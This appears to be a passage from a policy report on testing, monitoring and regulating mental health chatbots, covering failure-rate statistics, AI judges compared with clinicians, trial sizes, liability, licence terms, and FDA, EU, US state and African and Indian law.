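A chatbot that handles 300 simulated crises without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 tests, that is 1%, or about 100 failures in 10,000 crisis conversations.

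| Tests without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible | Failures in 10,000 crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 90, the size of VERA-MH's validation set | 3.3% | 333 |
| 160, the number of K-Bench cases with risk | 1.9% | 188 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a chatbot that fails once in every 1,000 crises has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests, so passing them all can't rule out rare failures. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

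The rule also works only if the tests are independent and resemble real crises. Three hundred rewordings of 30 stories are closer to 30 independent tests, for which the limit is about 10%. A service should therefore vary the patient's age, problem, dialect and openness, and include messages that contain spelling mistakes or mix two languages.

If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every test conversation, 300 conversations take 100 hours and 3,000 take 1,000 hours. The larger set is more than half a year's work for one of the district's five or six specialists, so a service may want another language model to read the conversations instead.

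### Why AI judges can't replace clinicians

Han and colleagues had GPT-5 score the same replies as their ten psychiatrists. The two disagreed about safety.

| Model | Safety score from psychiatrists | Safety score from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.33 | 3.90 |
| A.X 4.0 Light | 3.11 | 3.96 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.08 | 3.74 |

The psychiatrists rated GPT-4o clearly safer than the small models, but GPT-5 rated it slightly less safe than two of them. A service that relied on GPT-5's ratings could have chosen a small model for suicidal patients without knowing that it was less safe than GPT-4o.

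The paper's explanation is that GPT-5 gave nearly all the replies full marks for safety. If the table is correct, that can't be right, because its averages and spreads mean that at most 57% of any model's replies got a 5. Two other reasons are more likely. GPT-5 scored only 50 replies per model, once each, which is too few to detect a gap of 0.2 reliably. Han and colleagues had also chosen the small models' settings that GPT-5 scored highest, so the replies it judged were already tuned to score well with it. They recommend AI judges for early screening only, and the results support that.

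Other studies are more favourable. GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of K-Bench items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on only 89.4%. In VERA-MH, the AI judge's agreement with the consensus was 0.81, slightly above the clinicians' 0.77 with one another. A consensus removes individual slips, so almost any competent rater will agree more with it than with another individual, and these figures therefore don't show that the judges are better than clinicians. In VERA-MH, the psychologist on each three-person panel differed from the consensus in only 7 of 450 ratings, although this is partly because their own rating counted towards it.

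High agreement can also come from easy items. If two raters each call 90% of replies safe, they will agree 82% of the time even if they choose at random. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *MHSafeEval*, an AI judge agreed with experts on 78–87% of replies, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

The choice of judge matters too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three AI judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.75 for a Gemini model, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for a Kimi model. Combining the judges gave 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. The Gemini judge agreed perfectly with the humans about whether a reply had failed to refer the user for help, which is easy to see in the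 text, whereas embellishing a delusion is harder to define.

A small service can use an AI judge to screen 3,000 simulated conversations overnight, then have clinicians read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. The sample is essential because the judge may miss the same problems as the chatbot. A service working in Hausa or Nepali must first check the judge against its own clinicians, since good agreement in English is weak evidence of good agreement in other languages.

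### The first patients

In a supervised pilot, a few dozen consenting patients use the chatbot while a clinician reads every conversation the same day. The chat is open only when someone is on duty. The pilot mainly tests the service's procedures: whether alerts arrive, whether somebody answers them at busy hours, and whether patients understand they are talking to a program.

Simulations can't test these things, and they often leave out the safeguards as well. The benchmark comparisons in *Beyond Simulations* covered only the models, without the safety systems of the finished products. CARES-MDD shows why those systems need testing with real people. If it detects words such as "suicidal", "death" and "giving up", it stops the chat and shows crisis hotlines. A filter like this may react to a message about a grandfather's funeral and miss one from a patient whose mother has died and who writes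 that she wants to join her. Lo and colleagues' team also reviews the chatbot's content and responses every week, which is sensible for finding patterns but too slow for an emergency.

A pilot provides little evidence about rare harm. By the rule of three, if none of 50 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be 6%.

Research on real patients is scarce even for tools that never talk to them. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies, mostly on diagnosis, and found that only 13 checked a model against clinicians using real patients' data. The rest relied on exam questions, invented cases or social media posts. None of the 41 came from sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America, judging by the lead researchers' countries.

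*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of counselling chatbots. None reported a registered randomised trial or independent testing in real care, only three mentioned potential harms, and none had systematically checked its chatbot's safety with high-risk users. Eighteen used automatic language measures, some of which count how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. The review doesn't include the Therabot trial, which was published two months before the review's literature search, so the evidence is a little better than the review suggests.

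Testing is no better in health care as a whole. Jiang and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models, of which only 5% used real patient data. They also found that leading Chinese hospitals announced 37 deployments of the open-weight model DeepSeek within a month of the first, in February 2025, when almost no evaluations of it in health care had appeared. Half of the later studies tested it on 21 cases or fewer. Even with no failures in 21 cases, the true failure rate could still be about one in seven.

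### How large a trial?

A trial needs to compare the chatbot with what patients would otherwise have. If that is a lay counsellor, researchers use a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the chatbot is worse than the counsellor by more than a set margin.

Suppose the margin is 2 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale and scores have a standard deviation of 6. The service accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a tool that is really 2 points worse, which gives 1.96 in the formula. It also wants an 80% chance of passing a tool that is just as good, which gives 0.84.

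**people per group = 2 × 6² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 2² ≈ 142**

If 20% drop out, the trial must recruit 142 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 178 people per group, or 356 in total. The assumed standard deviation of 6 is realistic, since it was 6.27 among users of the Korean diary app. Using 6.27 would raise the number needed per group, before allowing for dropout, from 142 to 155.

The margin is the most important term in the formula. In the trial in Goa, India, lay counsellors' patients improved by about 0.48 of a standard deviation more than those in ordinary care, or roughly 3 points on this scale. A chatbot could therefore provide only a third of that benefit and still pass with a 2-point margin. A programme with good counsellors should set the margin at 1 point, which requires about 565 people per group.

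If patients would otherwise get only the usual basic care, the trial has to show that they do better with the chatbot, not just that they do no worse. With 142 people per group, it would also have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point advantage. Torous and Cipriani raise the possibility of comparing the chatbot with a "digital placebo", such as a chatbot that only discusses the weather, to find out whether the therapy itself helps.

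Tools for counsellors need larger trials because these trials randomise counsellors, and clients of the same counsellor tend to have similar results. With ten clients per counsellor and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their results, each group needs 206 clients (about 21 counsellors) instead of 142, an increase of 45%.

A tool can pass a non-inferiority trial more easily if the trial is run carelessly. If people in both groups hardly use what they were given, their results will be similar, and the chatbot will look as good as the counsellor. The researchers should therefore also check that the counsellors' clients improved about as much as in earlier trials.

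A clinic that starts 20 patients a month would need 18 months to recruit 356 people, while ten such clinics would need less than two. Nobody has to wait longer because of the trial. Most services can't launch everywhere at once, so they can draw lots to decide which clinics start first and compare those with the clinics that start later.

### Monitoring and stopping

A trial of this size can still miss rare harm. If none of the 178 chatbot users is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%. A service therefore has to keep checking for harm and decide in advance what would make it stop using the chatbot.

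The service should pause the chatbot at once after some events, such as a suicide attempt following a conversation in which it missed the danger, or an alert that nobody received. For less serious failures, the service can set a threshold. Suppose it tolerates incomplete crisis replies in 1% of crisis conversations and audits 300 such conversations. If the true rate were 1%, it would expect about three failures and would see seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable point to stop and investigate.

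The person who decides to stop using the chatbot shouldn't be the one who built it or raised the money for it. Patients also need warning and somewhere else to go. Torous and Cipriani point out that some users become attached to a chatbot and may get worse when it disappears, changes or refuses to discuss certain things. A service without counsellors could at least keep its referral list and crisis page running after it turns the chatbot off.

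### Keeping the version that passed

Test results apply to the whole set-up of model, instructions and settings. The warm instructions in K-Bench raised one small model's risk score by 18 points. Vowels and colleagues compared 30 pairs of set-ups that differed in how much the model reasoned before replying. More reasoning raised the risk score in 9 pairs and lowered it in 21. Grok 4.3 lost 4.6 points in one comparison, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 4.6 in another. Han and colleagues found that Llama put more English into its Korean replies when they raised a setting that controls how varied the wording is.

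A service should therefore record everything that affects a reply: the exact weights, how far they are compressed, the instructions, the settings, the guidance library and the crisis filter. With an open-weight model, it can keep the file it tested and use a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that nothing has changed. A service loses this advantage if it doesn't record which version it runs. Jiang and colleagues found that more than half of the Chinese hospital announcements omitted the version of DeepSeek installed, so outsiders couldn't tell which studies applied to it.

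A dated version of a proprietary model gives some of the same stability until the owner retires it. The service then has to retest at a time the owner chooses. To look for unannounced changes, the service can run the same 50 conversations every week and compare the replies. This check is also worthwhile for an open-weight model on another company's servers, since the host may compress the weights differently.

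| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A phone number in the referral list | Call the number |
| Instructions, settings or compression | Local-language tests and simulated crises |
| The model, or its fine-tuning | Both of these, then a short supervised pilot |
| The language, patient group or use | Every stage |

Owners retire models faster than researchers can run trials, so requiring a new controlled trial for every new model would be unrealistic. A service can instead run the old and new versions through the same tests, switch only if the new one does at least as well, and closely monitor the first patients who use it.

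A frozen model still needs maintenance. The software around it needs security updates, and people find new words for drugs and for wanting to die. It also makes sense to compare the frozen model with current ones each year. The AI judge needs freezing too, because if its owner changes it, a rise in the scores may reflect the new judge instead of a safer chatbot.

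## Who is responsible when the tool fails, and what does the law require?

When a chatbot fails a patient, the organisation that offered it usually bears most of the responsibility. The company that built the model has normally disclaimed or capped its liability, whether the model is open-weight or proprietary. Few regulators have checked such tools in advance. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that by November 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

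### Five parties and one missed warning

Any of five parties could be partly to blame in the following hypothetical case. A charity downloads Llama, fine-tunes it on counselling dialogues and offers the result to district clinics, while a hosting company runs the model. One night a patient tells the chatbot that her family would be better off without her. It recommends a warm drink and an early night, nobody gets an alert, and she attempts suicide.

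| Party | What it controls | How it could be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Meta) | The original training and the licence | It hid a dangerous fault that it knew about |
| Adapter (the charity) | Fine-tuning, instructions and stated purpose | It didn't repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning |
| Host | The servers, and sometimes how far the weights are compressed | It changed the compression without telling anyone |
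| Health service (the clinic) | Who uses the chatbot, and the crisis plan | It let high-risk patients use it with nobody on call |
| Supervising clinician | Reading conversations and answering alerts | They ignored an alert that arrived |

With a proprietary model, the developer is often the host too, and a clinic that writes its own instructions is the adapter.

To win a negligence claim, a patient typically has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused her injury. This is easiest to show against the clinic, which accepted her as a patient and chose the tool, and hardest against Meta, which never knew the clinic existed. Open weights help establish what went wrong, because an investigator can rerun the conversation on the same version of the model. If the owner of a proprietary model has retired that version, nobody outside the company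 can do this.

The supervising clinician can end up with blame that belongs to an employer. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, a participant asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" rule with too few humans. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Chase Chick, who runs a counselling app, replied that rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be held accountable when they can't keep up. The staffing requirement is sensible, but a nurse who gets more alerts than she can answer can't hire more staff. A fairer rule would hold the service responsible for staffing and the nurse only for her own decisions.

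### Licences, contracts and forbidden uses

The licence and policy terms below are those that applied in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic revise their terms often, so a service should keep a dated copy of the ones it accepts.

| Model | Terms | Restriction relevant to therapy | Liability the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT licence | None | None |
| Qwen3, Falcon-7B | Apache 2.0 licence | None | None, unless the law requires it |
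| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own licence and use policy | No unlicensed practice of medicine or another profession | None, and the user must cover claims against Meta that arise from its use |
| GPT models by API | OpenAI's services agreement and usage policies | No tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Up to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
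| Claude models by API | Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy | A qualified professional must review therapy or mental health output before a member of the public gets it | Up to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months |

All three open licences supply the weights "as is", without any promise that they work. A proprietary provider accepts slightly more liability, but the amount is trivial for a small clinic. At the prices in the cost section, a clinic that provides 20 ten-session courses a month with GPT-6 Luna pays about $26 a year for tokens, so it could recover roughly $26 at most under OpenAI's liability cap. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it could recover about $384.

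These terms bind the clinic, but the patient never agreed to them and may still be able to sue the developer directly. However, few patients in Kano could afford to sue a company in California.

Anthropic's review rule would in effect forbid a clinic from letting Claude counsel patients unsupervised, though it exempts general wellness advice, such as tips on sleep or stress. OpenAI's wording is looser, because "appropriate involvement" could mean a psychiatrist who reads every reply or one who helped to design the chatbot. Neither policy settles whether a lay counsellor with a few weeks' training counts as a qualified professional. A programme that depends on lay counsellors should get the provider's answer in writing, since the provider can close the programme's account. Meta can end a clinic's licence, but it can't switch off a copy of the model that the clinic has already downloaded.

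### When the charity becomes a manufacturer

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined digital mental health devices, for the purposes of the advisory meeting, as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Meta offers Llama for general use, so it hasn't made a medical device. A charity that fine-tunes Llama and offers it as a treatment for depression has given it a medical purpose and becomes the manufacturer. The charity could also become the manufacturer without fine-tuning, by giving the model instructions and claiming on a website that the model treats depression.

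In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, whoever built the underlying model. Developers could voluntarily give the FDA a file about a model, which manufacturers could cite with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and that the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

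The paper also raises the question of how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to a model. An organization that adapts its own copy of the weights can easily detect such changes, but it may find it harder to explain how the model came to behave as it does. For example, according to Anibal and colleagues, unpublished training probably caused DeepSeek's political bias, and a hospital that adapts the model can't describe that training to a regulator.

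None of this is binding yet. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

European law reaches a similar result. Under the EU's medical device rules, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from an independent body, which also makes it "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a team that fine-tunes a general model takes on the duties of a model developer only if its training uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning for a few hours on one graphics card falls far below that threshold, but the team still has the duties of whoever puts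 a high-risk system on the market. For medical devices, these duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by a year.

The EU's new product liability rules may matter more to an injured patient. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for its defects. Courts may have to decide whether the exemption covers weights that a company like Meta gives away under a restrictive licence. The rules apply to products sold in the EU, so they may not help a Kenyan patient whose chatbot came from a Dutch charity.

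### Wellness products

Most mental health chatbots avoid device regulation by offering "wellness" rather than treatment. The FDA divides software into three groups: software that isn't a device, low-risk devices for which it chooses not to enforce the rules, and devices it must review before sale. A chatbot marketed as help with stress, with a notice that it can't diagnose anything, can usually stay out of the third group. One marketed as a treatment for depression probably can't, even if the conversation is the same, and its maker would need clinical evidence.

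Ash, the mental health chatbot, is a wellness product. At the FDA's meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that such products are low-risk and that existing rules are enough. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Ash's own audit supports her point, since it found conversations involving suicide risk and self-injury. Users may still bring these problems to a product after a disclaimer has changed its legal category.

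A public clinic would find it harder to call its chatbot a wellness product. If the clinic gives the chatbot to people with depression, scores their PHQ-9 answers and alerts a nurse about suicide risk, it is plainly using the chatbot in medical care.

A tool's availability in the United States also doesn't mean it has been reviewed. Under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, makers of digital devices that the agency hasn't authorised can ask it not to enforce certain requirements while patients use the devices under a new government payment scheme. FDA guidance lists depression and anxiety among the conditions the pilot covers. GAO says two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review of their chatbots, but the designation doesn't guarantee authorisation.

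### Limits on AI therapy in American states

American states license therapists, and several have used that power to restrict chatbots. Ruder counts seven bans as of November 2026 in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the dates and rules for the five laws passed that year.

| State | Main rule | Start |
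|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not communicate therapeutically with clients | 2025 |
| Nevada | AI may not provide mental health care or claim to | 2025 |
| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may offer AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
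| Maine | AI may not provide therapy | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI may not provide therapy, and licensed therapists may use it only in limited ways | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make treatment decisions | 1 January 2027 |

A chatbot that never claims to be a professional may be able to comply with Tennessee's law, so "ban" is too strong a word for it. In Colorado, AI may communicate therapeutically with a client if the professional takes part in real time, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). Digital Health Insights reports that Vermont has an exception tied to approval by a research ethics or privacy board. This exception could let researchers run trials there.

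Poorer countries should be careful about copying these laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* reserves therapy for people with a state licence and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts religious counselling, public self-help material and peer support, which it limits to encouragement from people who have had mental health conditions, "without clinical intervention". A Friendship Bench grandmother who treats depression from a manual fits none of these exemptions. A ministry that copied the Act word for word could therefore outlaw task-sharing, which has much better evidence than any chatbot.

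The Act also forbids licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". This could rule out a classifier that scans messages for signs of suicide risk, one of the most useful safeguards a small clinic can have. But the Act lets a professional use AI to keep records or suggest a treatment plan, as long as the professional reviews the plan. If the software works from a recording of a session, the patient must first consent in writing. These last two provisions would suit most countries.

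Utah regulates therapy chatbots instead of banning them. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is AI and may not sell users' data, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. A supplier also gets a legal defence if it keeps proper records and has a written safety policy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains that the policy must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the supplier regularly tests it. The defence gives suppliers a reason to test their chatbots, but a chatbot could still work poorly even if its supplier has a good policy.

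These laws treat open-weight and proprietary models alike, but they are easier to enforce against a company that runs a service than against someone who downloads a model and talks to it at home. Newsday reports that app developers, policymakers and mental health advocates think the mixture of state laws doesn't do enough to protect users or hold the makers of harmful products accountable.

### Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India

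Besides their data protection laws, all four countries have a regulator with some authority over medical software.

| Country | Data protection law | Sending health data abroad | Medical device regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act 2019 | Needs the patient's consent and proof of safeguards | Pharmacy and Poisons Board |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act 2023 | Needs adequate protection at the destination, or another ground such as informed consent | National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control |
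| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 | Needs adequate protection, consent or another legal ground; sometimes the regulator's prior approval | South African Health Products Regulatory Authority |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Allowed unless the government restricts the destination | Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation |

Kenya's rule affects the choice of model most directly. A Kenyan clinic needs each patient's consent to send their messages abroad, whether to OpenAI or Anthropic or to an open-weight model on an American host. A clinic that runs a model on its own server in Nairobi doesn't need that consent for the model, though it may still need it for WhatsApp. Consent means little if a patient gives it during a crisis, so a clinic should ask at sign-up and offer another form of help to people who refuse.

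India's law is more permissive about transfers and has no separate category for health data. Most of its duties are due to start in May 2027, and older rules on sensitive data apply until then. But India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* of 2020 forbid AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may support a registered doctor, but the doctor must deliver the counselling personally. The guidelines govern remote care by doctors, so a wellness app can argue that they don't apply to it. A hospital that wants a chatbot to counsel its patients would find that much harder to argue.

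In 2025, South Africa's regulator published requirements for medical devices that use AI, and India's published draft guidance on medical software. But a regulator with the legal power to review a chatbot may not have staff who can do it. A reviewer of a counselling chatbot in isiZulu would need to know isiZulu and understand language models, clinical trials and suicide risk.

### What a ministry without reviewers can do

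WHO's 2024 guidance on large AI models in health divides duties among the developer of a model, the provider that adapts it and the organisation that deploys it. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for health care as resources permit, and that independent auditors check models in wide use.

A ministry can rely on another country's decision, as small regulators often do for medicines. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the agency's approach could become a model for regulators around the world (FDA (2026)). But the FDA has no decision on a mental health chatbot to rely on yet, and any future decision would apply to a particular version, for American patients and probably in English. A ministry could accept that decision as evidence about the software and still require local tests of language and crisis response.

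A foreign regulator may also assume safeguards that don't exist locally. In its paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for close monitoring afterwards. That could work in a country with a functioning incident-reporting system and enough clinicians to read the reports. A district with five or six specialists can't monitor closely, so it needs more evidence before launch.

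**It can set conditions when it buys.** A ministry doesn't need a new law to put these in a contract:

- The supplier names the exact model and version, and gives 90 days' notice before changing either.
- The ministry's testers can send the chatbot simulated crises whenever they like. Two speakers from MIT urged the FDA to require an interface for this.
- One organisation accepts responsibility for the finished tool, including the parts that others built, and carries insurance or a guarantee that reflects the possible harm.
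- The supplier reports serious incidents within a few days and hands over the relevant logs.
- The service states how many staff will answer alerts, and at what hours.

A large provider may refuse the third condition because it conflicts with its standard liability cap. An intermediary could accept the condition instead. It is easier to enforce against a local company than against one in San Francisco, but a guarantee is worthless if the company has no assets to pay a claim.

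A health ministry can keep a public register. Utah's filing process is a low-cost example. A supplier that wants to register a safety policy files its name and address, the chatbot's name, the policy and a fee, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. A ministry could also ask for the model version, languages, intended patients, test results and known incidents. At the FDA meeting, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called for a public list of cleared tools so that patients and clinicians could tell them from unreviewed ones.

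The use of DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals shows why disclosure should be compulsory. Jiang and colleagues found that 35 of 58 deployments at leading hospitals were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment, but none of the hospitals had published how it tested the model. Jiang and colleagues want existing rules to cover the organisations that adapt and use models as well as those that build them. People may mistake a listing in a register for approval, so each entry should state prominently whether anyone independent has checked the supplier's claims.

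### Do heavy rules favour large proprietary vendors?

Small developers fear that regulation will leave the market to big companies. At the FDA's meeting, the head of CooperSoft, a small digital health company, described the cost of getting a product approved and asked for lower fees and clearer evidence requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber speaks for large model developers as well as small firms.

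The concern is reasonable because testing a tool costs the same however few people use it. Suppose the 356-person trial described in the previous section costs $300 per participant, or about $107,000. That is 11 cents per user for a company with a million users, but $53 per user for a charity with 2,000. The charity is also more likely to be using an open-weight model, with no developer to help it prepare the paperwork.

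But weaker rules wouldn't necessarily help the charity. If nobody publishes test results, a clinic will tend to choose the name it knows, which is probably ChatGPT. A public register would let the developers of a small Swahili tool show that it handles crises better. Rules can also match the risk, requiring only a short filing for a counsellors' practice simulator but a trial for a chatbot for suicidal patients. Borges, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in psychological counseling*, propose certification before deployment and subsidised access to validated tools for poor communities. Subsidising the testing itself would answer the objection more directly. A funder could pay for one trial of an adapted open-weight model and let every clinic that uses the same version for the same patient group rely on the result.

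Some rules would favour proprietary vendors. A regulator that demanded a full account of a model's training would shut out most organisations that adapt open-weight models, because the models' developers haven't published one, whereas OpenAI could give the regulator its own in confidence. The EU AI Act may create this problem by accident. It excuses the developers of many open models from giving technical documents to the companies that build on them. This reduces the developers' work but leaves an adapter without information it may need for its own approval. Regulators could avoid this by asking mainly for test results on the finished tool, which a charity can produce as well as OpenAI.
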